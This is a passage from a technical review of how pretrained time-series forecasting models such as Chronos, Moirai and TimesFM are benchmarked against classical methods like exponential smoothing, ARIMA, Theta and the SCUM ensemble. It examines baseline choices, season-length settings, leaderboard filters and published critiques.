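| Single local methods | AutoETS, AutoARIMA, AutoTheta | AutoETS, AutoARIMA, AutoTheta | AutoETS, AutoARIMA, AutoTheta | None |
| Statistical ensemble | SCUM | None | SCUM | None |
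| Task-specific networks | DeepAR, TFT, PatchTST, DLinear, N-BEATS, N-HiTS, WaveNet | DeepAR, TFT, PatchTST, DLinear, N-BEATS, TiDE, Crossformer, iTransformer | DeepAR, TFT, PatchTST | None |
| Boosted trees | None | None | CatBoost, LightGBM | None |
| Language-model forecasters | LLMTime, GPT4TS | None | None | None |
| Pretrained models | Lag-Llama, Moirai, ForecastPFN | TimesFM, Chronos, Moirai, VisionTS | Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.5, TiRex, FlowState, Toto, Moirai-2.0, TabPFN-TS, Sundial | Twelve model families |

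The drift method extends the straight line between a series' first and last observations. ForecastPFN was trained only on synthetic series. VisionTS draws the series as an image and uses a model pretrained on photographs to fill in the forecast period. TabPFN-TS similarly turns each time step into a row of calendar features and passes the rows to a general model for tabular data.

All four teams ran the methods themselves. Copying scores from earlier publications takes less work, but it leaves out models newer than those publications. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the report on the latest version of the tabular model TabPFN, does this for two benchmarks of ordinary tables, using the published scores unchanged.

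### The Chronos line-up of 2024

Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos on 42 datasets, 15 in-domain and 27 zero-shot, against 18 other methods. They tested LLMTime and ForecastPFN only on the zero-shot datasets. The figures below are geometric means of the relative scores, with seasonal naive at 1. Each row gives the best result in its group and the method that achieved it.

| Group | In-domain, MASE | In-domain, WQL | Zero-shot, MASE | Zero-shot, WQL |
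|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Chronos | 0.695 | 0.564 | 0.823 | 0.645 |
| Task-specific networks | 0.740 (PatchTST) | 0.601 (PatchTST) | 0.810 (PatchTST) | 0.639 (TFT) |
| Other pretrained models | 0.806 (Moirai) | 0.670 (Moirai) | 0.876 (Moirai) | 0.696 (Moirai) |
| GPT4TS | 0.871 | Point forecasts only | 0.895 | Point forecasts only |
| LLMTime | Not run | Not run | 0.962 | 0.804 |
| Statistical ensemble | 0.940 | 1.060 | 0.838 | 0.728 |
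| Single local methods | 0.941 (AutoARIMA) | 0.876 (AutoARIMA) | 0.875 (AutoTheta) | 0.761 (AutoARIMA) |

On the in-domain datasets, Chronos had the lowest MASE and WQL. Its error was 6% lower than that of PatchTST, the best neural network, which had trained on the same datasets. Its MASE was 26% lower than that of SCUM, the statistical ensemble. On the zero-shot datasets, Chronos was slightly behind the best networks on both measures, by no more than 2%. Its MASE was only 2% lower than SCUM's, but its WQL was 11% lower.

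The classical methods look so much weaker in the in-domain half partly because of the datasets it includes. Nine of the 15 in-domain datasets record energy use or transport, and only one has monthly or less frequent data, compared with 15 of the 27 zero-shot datasets. Ansari and colleagues note that seasonal naive was competitive with the local methods on the in-domain data, which they attribute to strong seasonal patterns.

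The ensemble's in-domain WQL of 1.060, worse than seasonal naive, is due almost entirely to one dataset. On the air-quality measurements from the 2018 KDD Cup, a data-science competition, SCUM had a WQL of 7.63 and seasonal naive 0.56. Over the other 14 datasets, the geometric mean of its WQL relative to seasonal naive works out at 0.88. Its MASE on the air-quality data was slightly better than that of seasonal naive, so the serious problem was in its predicted distributions. A forecaster would notice this failure at once, but it is hidden in a table of averages.

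Of the three other pretrained models, only Moirai was competitive. ForecastPFN's zero-shot MASE was 2.45 times that of seasonal naive, a rule with no parameters, and Lag-Llama's was 1.29 times. Ansari and colleagues note that Moirai may have had an advantage, because its developers had pretrained it on many of the test datasets.

The second version of the Chronos paper added LLMTime, Lag-Llama and Moirai to the main results, and the third added SCUM at the suggestion of an anonymous journal reviewer. With SCUM included, Chronos leads the best classical method by 2% in MASE on zero-shot point forecasts. Without it, the best classical method would have been AutoTheta, and the lead would have been 6%. The paper's overview still says that Chronos models "comfortably outperform" the statistical baselines on zero-shot data, which is fair for probabilistic forecasts but generous for point forecasts.

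The third version also fixed an off-by-one error in the team's code for converting bin numbers back into values. The error had made the Chronos forecasts worse, and fixing it improved the results significantly without retraining the models. The code for any of the 18 baselines could contain a similar error, and the team has less reason to look for one there.

Amazon has replaced Chronos twice, with Chronos-Bolt and then Chronos-2. But the set of baselines Chronos was compared with is still one of the widest for any release, which makes it a useful reference for judging later comparisons.

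### GIFT-Eval in 2024 and since

Aksu and colleagues built GIFT-Eval to test pretrained models on broad data. Its test set has 144,000 series and 177 million observations, and a separate, non-overlapping pretraining set has about 230 billion observations. They ran 17 kinds of model on 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon.

In 2024 the winner was a task-specific network. PatchTST had the best average on all three of the summary measures. One of these is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a close relative of the quantile loss, again divided by the score of seasonal naive:

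| Model | Kind | Relative CRPS | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | Task-specific | 0.563 | 5.72 |
| Moirai, large | Pretrained | 0.593 | 5.99 |
| TFT | Task-specific | 0.596 | 6.76 |
| iTransformer | Task-specific | 0.626 | 6.37 |
| Chronos, largest tested | Pretrained | 0.629 | 8.31 |
| TimesFM | Pretrained | 0.683 | 8.55 |
| AutoARIMA | Local | 0.811 | 13.15 |

The results are closer when counted by first places. A task-specific network came first in 46 of the 97 combinations, a pretrained model in 43 and a local method in 8. Crossformer had the most first places of any model, with 16, but Aksu and colleagues put it in the appendix, along with AutoETS and DLinear, to keep the main results tables readable. The main tables therefore don't show how often the pretrained models lost to Crossformer.

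The best model depended on the horizon. At short horizons, the largest Chronos had a relative CRPS of 0.586 and PatchTST had 0.628. At long horizons, PatchTST had 0.437 and the best pretrained model, the mid-sized Moirai, had 0.501. Aksu and colleagues attribute the decline of TimesFM and Chronos at long horizons to iterated forecasting. They also warn that TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai had already trained on parts of the test data. If this gave them an advantage, the count of 43 first places is an overestimate.

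In 2024, GIFT-Eval included neither a statistical ensemble nor a boosted-tree method. Its results therefore could not show whether Moirai would have beaten a combination of the benchmark's three local methods, though Moirai probably would have, given its wide lead over AutoARIMA (0.593 against 0.811).

By 2026 pretrained models held the top of the public leaderboard, but claims to first place there usually cover only some of the entries. IBM Research announced that FlowState-r1.1 ranked first for point forecasts among zero-shot, replicable models without leakage, and that its PatchTST-FM-r1 ranked first for probabilistic forecasts among replicable, non-agentic models without leakage. "Non-agentic" excludes submissions built around an AI agent. IBM's *Granite TimeSeries PatchTST-FM Model Card* lists PatchTST-FM-r1 among the top five replicable, zero-shot models on 25 March 2026. Both statements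 about PatchTST-FM-r1 can be true, because they use different filters and may refer to different days.

PatchTST-FM is close in design to PatchTST, the network that beat the pretrained models in 2024. Its developers kept the patches and the Transformer, scaled the model up to about 260 million parameters and pretrained it on public data. According to Red Hat Research Quarterly, it finished ahead of FlowState, TimesFM-2.5, TiRex and a version of Chronos-2 on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard after models with leakage were excluded. The 2024 comparisons of task-specific and pretrained architectures were therefore partly comparisons of training on one dataset with training on many.

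On 31 August 2026, Google Research's *TimesFM-3* announced a model that forecasts several related series together and, according to Google, "significantly" outperforms others on the major benchmarks. DataNorth's *Google releases TimesFM-3* reports that, by Google's figures, the model ranked first among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, for both point and probabilistic forecasts. The named competitors were Chronos-2, the Toto 2.0 family from the monitoring company Datadog, and Google's own TimesFM-2.5.

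### The order in fev-bench

Fev-bench compares 21 methods, the most of any current benchmark. Shchur and colleagues show a selection in the main text and all 21 in the appendix. The list below includes every pretrained model and the strongest baseline of each kind. Run time is the median across tasks for 100 series, including any training.

| Method | Developer or kind | Skill, SQL | Skill, MASE | Seconds per 100 series |
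|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 47.3% | 35.5% | 0.8 |
| TiRex | NXAI | 42.6% | 30.0% | 0.2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Google | 42.2% | 30.2% | 1.9 |
| TabPFN-TS | Prior Labs | 41.5% | 29.8% | 109.4 |
| Toto-1.0 | Datadog | 40.8% | 28.2% | 22.3 |
| FlowState | IBM | 39.9% | 27.8% | 2.3 |
| Moirai-2.0 | Salesforce | 39.3% | 27.2% | 0.4 |
| Chronos-Bolt | Amazon | 38.9% | 26.5% | 0.3 |
| Sundial | Tsinghua University | 33.4% | 24.7% | 8.0 |
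| TFT | Task-specific network | 32.2% | 20.5% | 828.8 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 23.0% | 23.7% | 29.5 |
| Statistical ensemble | Local methods | 20.7% | 16.4% | 146.9 |

Chronos-2's error is 22% lower than TFT's under SQL and 15% lower than CatBoost's under MASE. These margins are much larger than the original Chronos had over the best networks in 2024. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the datasets and baseline settings differ, but Chronos-2's lead is too wide for a slightly better baseline to close.

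Shchur and colleagues conclude that every pretrained model beats the strongest statistical and task-specific methods by a wide margin, in accuracy and in speed. But their appendix shows only a small accuracy margin for Sundial, which the main table omits. Its skill score is about one point above TFT's under SQL, where TFT has the higher win rate (51.4% against 48.0%), and one point above CatBoost's under MASE. In the speed comparison, the pretrained models ran on a graphics card and the statistical methods on 16 processor cores. The main table also omits LightGBM and AutoTheta, which take 3.0 and 3.3 seconds per 100 series. Both are faster than Toto, Sundial and TabPFN-TS, even though those models ran on better hardware. LightGBM's MASE error is about 7% higher than Chronos-Bolt's, which may be acceptable to a retail chain without graphics cards.

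TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0 do not appear in this revision of the paper, which cites work from October 2026, so Google's claim to first place on fev-bench rests on its own run of the benchmark. If TimesFM-3 beats Chronos-2 on the same 100 tasks, it very probably beats the baselines too, because Chronos-2 leads all of them by wide margins. If the tasks differed, beating a strong rival would be little evidence that a model also beats the methods that rival had beaten.

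In September 2026, Prior Labs also reported that its general model for tables, without any fine-tuning on time series, did better on fev-bench than TabPFN-TS-3, the version it had adapted to forecasting. Both models are the company's own, so the comparison is useful mainly to people choosing between them.

### Reasons that the authors state

Authors explain some of their choices, usually in half a sentence. One reason they give is common use. Ansari and colleagues measured everything against seasonal naive because it is simple and popular, and they kept the most commonly used datasets for the zero-shot test. AutoETS, AutoARIMA and AutoTheta are included for a similar reason, since readers expect to find them.

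Whether a comparison includes a pretrained model depends on access. Ansari and colleagues included models with publicly available weights, as did Aksu and colleagues. Shchur and colleagues asked for a public implementation, good results on existing benchmarks such as GIFT-Eval, and the ability to run on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. These rules are sensible, but they allow a company that sells forecasts only through its own online service to stay out of every independent table and publish its own comparison instead.

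Convenient software probably influences the choice of baselines more than authors acknowledge. Chronos, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench all include the same three automatic local methods, and all take them from one free package, StatsForecast. Most of the neural baselines in the Chronos paper come from a second package, GluonTS. Adding a method with a well-maintained implementation in one of these packages takes an afternoon, while one that exists only as an old research repository may take a week and may then break.

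Computing time and expense have shaped the choice of baselines more visibly. LLMTime took about 0.8 seconds per forecast value on a machine with eight graphics cards. Ansari and colleagues estimated that it would need 92 hours to forecast the traffic data, with 862 series, 24 steps and 20 sampled futures. The same arithmetic gives nearly five months for the 100,014 series of the Dominick retail data. They left out the largest datasets. They also tested only one language model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, because OpenAI's models would have been too expensive.

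Limits on run time can also affect how the included baselines are run. To avoid long run times, Shchur and colleagues gave the local methods only the last 1,000 observations of each series and capped the season length at 200 steps. Five-minute data has 288 steps per day, so none of these methods could fit a daily cycle in it.

The need for probabilistic forecasts also affects which baselines are included and how they are run. GPT4TS and ForecastPFN produce only point forecasts, so Ansari and colleagues scored them on MASE and left them out of the WQL tables. Aksu and colleagues instead attached a small probabilistic output layer to networks that lacked one. For PatchTST and DLinear, Ansari and colleagues tried both the original point-forecast training and a probabilistic version, and reported the probabilistic one because it was consistently better.

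TS-Arena gives the most explicit reason for using weak baselines. Its four simple forecasting rules set a minimum standard that makes scores interpretable, and a pretrained model that cannot beat seasonal naive has something wrong with it. This makes sense as a sanity check, but none of the rules can represent a trend, and a forecaster who already uses exponential smoothing cannot learn from the leaderboard whether to switch.

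### Reasons that critics infer

Critics suspect that authors also have motives they don't state, most often that they pick baselines they can beat. Zeng and colleagues raised a version of this suspicion when they complained that the early Transformer papers compared direct forecasts with iterated ones. Hyndman's question about how the classical methods were tuned raises a similar concern, because even a well-known method is easy to beat if it is untuned.

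The Chronos paper includes strong baselines but does not tune them. Ansari and colleagues reported that PatchTST and TFT beat their own model on new data, and they added the strongest classical baseline a reviewer proposed. However, they kept the baseline software's default settings, with no tuning per dataset or globally, while Aksu and colleagues searched extensively over the settings of every network in GIFT-Eval. On probabilistic forecasts, PatchTST's error was 6% higher than that of the largest Chronos on the zero-shot datasets, but 5% lower than that of the best pretrained model in GIFT-Eval. Overlap between the pretrained models' training data and the test data cannot explain the difference, since it should have helped those models. The difference may come from the tuning or, just as plausibly, from the longer horizons in GIFT-Eval.

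In at least one documented case, the late addition of SCUM to the Chronos paper, a baseline was included to satisfy reviewers. SCUM improved the comparison, but reviewer pressure can also lead to baselines that add little. Eight of the 18 baselines in the Chronos paper are networks trained or fine-tuned on each dataset, and only two or three of those eight are close enough to the top to affect any conclusion. The others mainly show familiarity with the literature.

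Commercial interest is the hardest to judge. Most of the benchmarks belong to companies that also build models. Salesforce has GIFT-Eval and Moirai. Amazon employees did most of the work on fev-bench and on Chronos, and Datadog has both Toto and BOOM, the benchmark from which the BOOMLET tasks in fev-bench come. In the two cases for which complete tables exist, the evidence points in different directions:

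- In GIFT-Eval's first results, Salesforce's best model came second to a network from a 2022 paper, and Aksu and colleagues named that network the winner.
- In fev-bench, Amazon's newest model comes first. Chronos-2 is also one of only two pretrained models there that can use covariates such as promotions, and nearly half of the tasks supply some.

The second fact doesn't show bias, since covariates matter in practice and other developers can add support for them. It does show how a company can tilt a benchmark without acting improperly, by testing for the capabilities it considers important and then building a model that has them. Inferring intent from the result is a guess. It is safer to compare rankings across benchmarks with different owners. Chronos-2 was also near the top of benchmarks run by others, and Google still treated it as one of the models to beat in August 2026.

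Self-interest is easier to see in company announcements than in benchmark papers. IBM claimed two first places, each under a different set of leaderboard filters, and Google claimed first place across three benchmarks. A company can choose which filters to apply and when to check the leaderboard, and it doesn't have to announce lower rankings.

### A field of pretrained models only

Since 2024, comparisons have included more pretrained models and fewer task-specific networks. Pretrained models made up 3 of the 18 baselines in the Chronos paper, 4 of the 17 kinds of model in GIFT-Eval and 9 of the 21 in fev-bench. TS-Arena compares 12 families of pretrained models, in 27 versions, with four naive rules. The number of task-specific networks fell from seven or eight to three in fev-bench and none in TS-Arena.

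The change is partly because few pretrained models had public weights in early 2024, so there were few to compare against. Benchmark papers still include classical methods. Fev-bench runs the same three local methods and the same ensemble as the Chronos paper, and adds boosted trees, which neither of the 2024 line-ups had. But classical methods have become less visible in the places most people look, which are the top of the leaderboards and the announcements, where the baselines named are other pretrained models.

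The Chronos results show how leaving out classical and neural baselines can mislead readers. If the zero-shot table had included only pretrained models and the prompted language model, the largest Chronos would have ranked first in MASE, and its 6% lead over Moirai, the next best model, would have looked like a clear win. In the full table, PatchTST ranks ahead of Chronos, and the errors of N-HiTS, N-BEATS and the statistical ensemble are all within 2% of Chronos's. The pretrained models rank in the same order in both tables, but readers of the shorter one could not see that a forecaster could have done as well without any of them.

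If a leaderboard reports every score relative to seasonal naive, as GIFT-Eval does, readers can compare a new model's relative CRPS with AutoARIMA's 0.811 from 2024, provided that the tasks and scoring have stayed the same. Ranks alone don't allow this comparison, because tenth place among pretrained models might mean an error 5% above the leader's or 50% above it. In the second case, the tenth model may well be worse than exponential smoothing.

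Averages also hide cases where an old method is still the right choice. GIFT-Eval includes a group of 22 series sampled every ten seconds. In 2024, AutoTheta came first in all six of the group's combinations, with a relative CRPS of 0.450, compared with 0.934 for the best pretrained model there and 1.82 for TimesFM. Newer pretrained models may have closed that gap, but readers can't tell from a leaderboard that omits AutoTheta.

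## Exponential smoothing, ARIMA, Theta and their combinations as baselines

A leaderboard that leaves out classical methods hides the cases where they win, and one that includes them can still mislead if they were run with poor settings. AutoETS, AutoARIMA and AutoTheta need little configuration, but the user has to supply the season length, and a wrong value can double their errors.

### How the automatic methods fit one series

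AutoETS is the automatic version of exponential smoothing. In its full additive form, the model keeps a running level $\ell$, a slope $b$ and one seasonal effect $s$ for each step of the season. It updates them with every new observation:

$$\ell_t = \alpha(y_t - s_{t-m}) + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1})$$

$$b_t = \beta(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\,b_{t-1}$$

$$s_t = \gamma(y_t-\ell_{t-1}-b_{t-1}) + (1-\gamma)\,s_{t-m}$$

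The forecast for $h$ steps ahead is the last level, plus $h$ times the last slope, plus the latest seasonal effect for that month.

AutoETS fits many variants of this model. The trend can be absent, straight or flattening, and the season can be absent, constant in size or proportional to the level. For each variant, the software searches for the weights and starting values that make the observed history most probable. A variant with more parameters nearly always fits the history better, so AutoETS compares the variants by a criterion that penalizes parameters,

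$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1},$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the history, $k$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of observations. The variant with the lowest value produces the forecast.

For the umbrella series, a model with a trend and a monthly season has 17 parameters, most of them starting values for the seasonal effects, while the simplest model has 3. With 120 months of data, their AICc penalties are about 40 and 6, so AutoETS selects the larger model only if it cuts the squared one-month-ahead error by about a quarter. With 36 months, it would have to cut that error by more than 80%.

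AutoARIMA usually follows an algorithm that Hyndman and Khandakar published in 2008. It first decides how to difference the series. If the seasonal pattern is strong, it subtracts from each value the value one season earlier, then uses a statistical test to decide whether to subtract the previous value as well. Next it fits four simple models to the differenced series and keeps the one with the lowest AICc. It then tries neighbouring models, which use one more or one fewer past value or past error, and stops when no neighbour scores better. The search usually tries only a small part of the 324 combinations of past values and errors that the default limits allow.

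Theta starts by testing whether values one season apart are correlated. If they are, it divides the seasonal pattern out. It then fits a straight line $a+bt$ to the rest and builds new series of the form

$$Z_\theta(t) = \theta y_t + (1-\theta)(a+bt).$$

With $\theta=0$ the series becomes its fitted straight line, and with $\theta=2$ every value lies twice as far from that line as before. Theta extrapolates the first series, forecasts the second with simple exponential smoothing, averages the two forecasts and restores the seasonality. Hyndman and Billah showed in 2003 that the result equals simple exponential smoothing with a drift of half the line's slope. If umbrella sales have risen by two a month, Theta's forecasts rise by about one a month. The optimised version estimates $\theta$ from the data, and the dynamic version also re-estimates the line at every step. AutoTheta fits four variants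 and keeps the one with the smallest error on the historical data.

None of the three methods estimates the season length $m$. StatsForecast, the package used in most published comparisons, sets $m = 1$ by default, which means no season. A user who forgets to change it gets three non-seasonal models.

### Settings that weaken them

The table shows how these settings work in practice, giving MASE for six of the zero-shot datasets in the final version of the Chronos paper, by Ansari and colleagues.

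| Dataset | Largest Chronos | SCUM | AutoETS | AutoTheta | AutoARIMA | Seasonal naive | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian electricity, half-hourly | 1.333 | 1.427 | 2.391 | 0.897 | 1.393 | 1.253 | 2.362 |
| Transformers (ETT), 15 minutes | 0.741 | 0.673 | 1.183 | 0.583 | 0.879 | 1.169 | 1.164 |
| Texas electricity (ERCOT), hourly | 0.617 | 1.308 | 2.826 | 1.306 | 1.284 | 0.761 | 4.234 |
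| Cash withdrawals (NN5), daily | 0.573 | 1.052 | 1.039 | 1.073 | 1.214 | 1.292 | 1.292 |
| Walmart sales (M5), daily | 0.944 | 1.096 | 1.101 | 1.100 | 1.057 | 1.399 | 1.399 |
| M4 yearly | 3.606 | 3.013 | 3.374 | 3.124 | 3.730 | 3.974 | 3.974 |

StatsForecast's AutoETS, like the R function it copies, ignores any season longer than 24 steps. A day is 48 steps in half-hourly data and 96 in quarter-hourly data, so AutoETS did not model the daily cycle in the first two datasets, and its errors there were within 2% of those of the plain naive forecast. AutoTheta did model the cycle, and on the transformer data it had the second-lowest error of all 24 methods, 21% below that of the largest Chronos model.

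Ansari and colleagues state that they used a season length of 7 for daily data, but their results suggest it was almost certainly 1. Naive and seasonal naive have identical MASE and WQL scores on all six daily datasets for which both methods have results, including the two in the table. With a season length of 7, naive would repeat yesterday's value and seasonal naive would repeat last week's, which cannot give the same error on six datasets. Every classical method therefore probably forecast cash withdrawals and supermarket sales, which have strong weekly patterns, without a weekly season.

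The error is large enough to matter, because the largest Chronos model leads SCUM by only 2% in zero-shot MASE. The two would have tied if SCUM's MASE on the cash withdrawals alone had been about 0.65 instead of 1.05. A score of 0.65 is plausible for a classical ensemble that models weekly seasonality, since seven of the eight task-specific networks, including the very simple DLinear, scored between 0.55 and 0.61 on the same data.

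Electricity demand repeats daily, weekly and yearly, but each of these methods accepts only one season. With a 24-hour season, they can't anticipate the change in demand at weekends. With a 168-hour season, AutoETS drops the seasonal component, and AutoARIMA may have to keep track of more than 300 past values at each step, which makes it very slow. On the Texas data, all three methods did much worse than seasonal naive. Forecasters can handle several seasons by, for example, separating out the daily and weekly patterns before fitting a simple model to what is left. StatsForecast includes a method for this, but none of the sets of baselines in Chronos, GIFT-Eval, fev-bench or TS-Arena does.

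To save time, Ansari and colleagues gave AutoARIMA only the last 1,000 observations of each series, and AutoETS and AutoTheta the last 2,500. At 15-minute intervals, 1,000 observations cover about ten days, which is too short to estimate a weekly pattern. Chronos received at most 512 steps, so it had no more history than the baselines. But the truncation matters when these baselines are compared with newer pretrained models, which accept thousands of steps.

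Time limits have a similar effect, because a failed run counts as a seasonal naive forecast. The choice of software can also matter. In a 2026 simulation, one automatic method scored very differently in two libraries.

### Why combinations became the classical standard

Forecasting competitions established which classical methods deserve to be baselines. In the M1 competition of 1982, simple methods such as exponential smoothing often beat more elaborate ones. Theta won M3 in 2000. M4, in 2018, compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. Its winner combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent network, the first time a neural forecaster had beaten the traditional methods. But 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical models, and none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat the organizers' benchmark, a simple average of three exponential smoothing methods.

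SCUM, the "simple combination of univariate models", was Petropoulos and Svetunkov's entry in the M4 competition, where it finished sixth. It takes the median of four forecasts, from AutoETS, AutoARIMA, dynamic optimised Theta and complex exponential smoothing (CES). CES is an exponential smoothing variant that can represent both trending and stable series without requiring a choice between them.

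Averaging helps because different models make partly different mistakes. If $K$ unbiased forecasts each have error variance $\sigma^2$ and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big).$$

When forecast errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$, averaging two forecasts reduces the typical error by 5%, averaging four reduces it by 8%, and averaging any number reduces it by less than 11%. Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, found similar diminishing gains with ten machine-learning and neural models on two retail datasets, where combinations of two or three were often nearly as accurate as larger ones. Estimating the best weight for each model seldom beats an equal average, because errors in the weights cancel the gain.

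A combination also removes the need to pick the best single method in advance. On the yearly M4 series in the table, the ensemble beat AutoETS, AutoTheta and AutoARIMA. Over all 27 zero-shot datasets, its MASE was 4% lower than that of AutoTheta, the best single method, and 12% lower than that of AutoETS.

Averaging forecasts cannot correct an error that all of them share, such as a missing weekly season, and on the cash withdrawals SCUM did no better than AutoETS alone.

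### Nixtla's test of Chronos

Soon after Amazon released Chronos in 2024, the forecasting company Nixtla compared it with this combination. Nixtla had an interest in both sides of the comparison, since it develops StatsForecast and sells its own pretrained model, TimeGPT.

Nixtla's *A Statistical Ensemble of traditional methods is 10% more accurate* (2024) reported that the ensemble had 10% lower CRPS and MASE than Chronos and 11% lower symmetric percentage error, and was five times as fast. The test used twelve datasets with about 52,300 series, nine-tenths of them from M4: the yearly, quarterly and monthly series of M1, M3 and a tourism competition, a small M3 group labelled "other", and the yearly and quarterly series of M4. Nixtla chose only datasets that Chronos had not trained on, which excluded the monthly, weekly, daily and hourly M4 series.

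At the time, the Chronos paper included no ensemble to compare this with. The paper added SCUM only in its third version, in November 2024, in which Chronos has its 2% lead.

Most of the difference between the two results comes from the choice of datasets. Eight of Nixtla's twelve datasets are the M1, M3 and M4 series in Chronos's zero-shot set. On these eight, SCUM's MASE is 9% lower than the largest Chronos model's and its WQL is 8% lower, so Amazon's own numbers nearly reproduce Nixtla's. On the other 19 zero-shot datasets, SCUM's MASE is about 7% higher than Chronos's, which is enough to put Chronos ahead overall. Those 19 include the cash withdrawals and the Walmart sales, for which the ensemble probably had the wrong season length.

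Two technical details probably played a smaller part:

- Nixtla installed Chronos from Amazon's public code, which at that time almost certainly contained the off-by-one error that the third version of the paper corrected. The error shifted every forecast by one bin, or about 0.7% of the series' average level. That hardly matters for umbrella sales, but it does for an economic series that changes by 2 or 3% a year.
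- Nixtla's code stored each history in a compact number format with two or three significant digits, so a value of 5,123 became 5,120. Chronos's own bins are about as coarse, so this is unlikely to have cost much.

The speed comparison is weaker evidence than the accuracy comparison. The ensemble ran on a machine with 96 virtual processor cores, while Chronos ran on one with a single mid-range graphics card. The code also passed series to Chronos eight at a time instead of its default 32, and small batches of short series leave most of a graphics card idle. The later Chronos-2 reversed the order, running far faster than the statistical ensemble in fev-bench.

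Nixtla's comparison showed that the first Chronos was less accurate than a freely available combination of classical methods on yearly, quarterly and monthly competition series. The comparison's title is broader than this result because it specifies neither the kind of data nor the frequencies.

### The criticism by Bergmeir and Hyndman

Bergmeir (2024), in *LLMs and Foundational Models*, argued that pretrained forecasting models were not yet as good as hoped. In a conference talk, *Fundamental limitations of foundational forecasting models* (2024), he argued that training on ever more data does not always help and that common but inadequate evaluation practices conceal this. Hyndman, who developed much of the standard software for automatic forecasting, took up the argument in August 2026, writing that the statistical benchmarks in papers on pretrained models are often badly implemented,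 selective or absent. He added that authors "routinely" compared their models with classical methods that lacked tuning or the averaging that made them strong. Hyndman is not disinterested either, as he co-wrote a forecasting textbook with the developers of TimeGPT and StatsForecast.

TS-Arena lacks classical baselines, but Chronos, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench all include automatic versions of exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta.

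The criticism that evaluations omit ensembles of classical methods is better supported. GIFT-Eval included no such ensemble in 2024, and neither did the first two versions of the Chronos paper. When a later version added one, Chronos's zero-shot lead over the best classical method fell from 6% to 2% in MASE.

Tuning these methods differs from tuning a neural network because they select their form and estimate their parameters automatically. That mainly leaves the season length, the amount of history and the handling of several seasons to set. The Chronos results show that even a careful paper can get these settings wrong. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (Olivares, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) points to another likely case. The first Moirai paper reported errors 94% lower than those of exponential smoothing on the hourly M4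 series, and 77% higher on quarterly tourism. The 94% gap is hard to explain unless the exponential smoothing had no daily cycle.

Bad settings can also hurt pretrained models. Olivares and colleagues found that Moirai's automatic choice of patch size often led to "catastrophic results", so they set it by hand. In their results on yearly M4 data, a small Moirai model's error is 80% higher than the ensemble's. In the Chronos paper, the errors of the two larger Moirai models are 19% and 39% higher than SCUM's. Both model size and settings may contribute to the difference.

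Better settings for the classical baselines could plausibly overturn Chronos's 2% lead from 2024, but they are unlikely to overturn the results in fev-bench, where Chronos-2's MASE is 23% below that of the statistical ensemble. The ensemble would still be about 8% behind even if, contrary to the available evidence, it had used the wrong season on every daily and weekly dataset there (a little over a third of the total) and correcting this cut its error by 40% on each. Bergmeir and Hyndman are right about how authors have run the classical baselines, but this doesn't explain the newest models' lead on broad benchmarks.

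### The cross-frequency study

Olivares and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, set up a comparison meant to avoid these faults. Two of them, Michael Mahoney and Andrew Gordon Wilson, also co-wrote the Chronos paper. They study "cross-frequency transfer learning", the practice of training one model on hourly, daily, monthly and yearly series together, as most developers of pretrained models do. One hourly series can contain more observations than hundreds of yearly ones, so the hourly data dominates the training.

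The team trained four networks from scratch in a common framework: N-BEATS, PatchTST, the Chronos-Bolt architecture, and MQCNN, a convolutional network that predicts quantiles. They trained on 1.58 billion private retail demand series, ranging from daily to yearly, and on artificial series built from trends, cycles and noise, so none of these networks had seen the test data. The test data were 15 datasets from M1, M3, M4 and the tourism competition, with just over 100,000 series. The team also tested Moirai, TabPFN, TimesFM and a small Chronos-Bolt as released. They kept the competitions' original horizons and criticized GIFT-Eval for extending them by ten times or more.

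The baselines were AutoARIMA and SCUM from StatsForecast. SCUM's forecast was the mean of its four members' forecasts instead of the median, and its variance was the mean of their variances. This variance is a cautious choice. If the members' errors were independent, as the paper assumes, the variance of the averaged forecast would be only a quarter as large, but the errors of four models fitted to the same series are far from independent.

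Olivares and colleagues conclude that the statistical methods had the lowest error on 11 of the 15 datasets, and beat the best pretrained models by 8.2% in scaled CRPS and 20% in MASE. Their detailed results give these claims less support than the abstract suggests. The better of AutoARIMA and SCUM beats all four retail-trained networks on 9 datasets in scaled CRPS and on only 5 in MASE. The table shows MASE for the largest datasets and a few others. In this study, MASE is the error divided by seasonal naive's error on the same test period, so seasonal naive scores 1.

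| Dataset | Series | SCUM | PatchTST, trained on retail data | Chronos-Bolt, small | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 monthly | 48,000 | 0.811 | 0.800 | 0.948 | 0.605 |
| M4 quarterly | 24,000 | 0.838 | 0.795 | 0.887 | 0.695 |
| M4 yearly | 23,000 | 0.814 | 0.700 | 0.789 | 0.667 |
| M3 monthly | 1,428 | 0.721 | 0.795 | 0.880 | 0.709 |
| M3 quarterly | 756 | 0.821 | 0.852 | 0.879 | 0.882 |
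| Tourism monthly | 366 | 0.333 | 0.865 | 0.636 | 0.357 |
| Tourism yearly | 518 | 0.791 | 0.588 | 0.562 | 0.924 |

If every series counts equally, PatchTST's average MASE over all 15 datasets is about 5% lower than SCUM's, the opposite of the published summary. The paper does not give the weights behind its 20% figure. SCUM does better on probabilistic forecasts. On the three largest M4 datasets, which hold nine-tenths of the series, its scaled CRPS is about 3% lower than that of the best retail-trained network on each.

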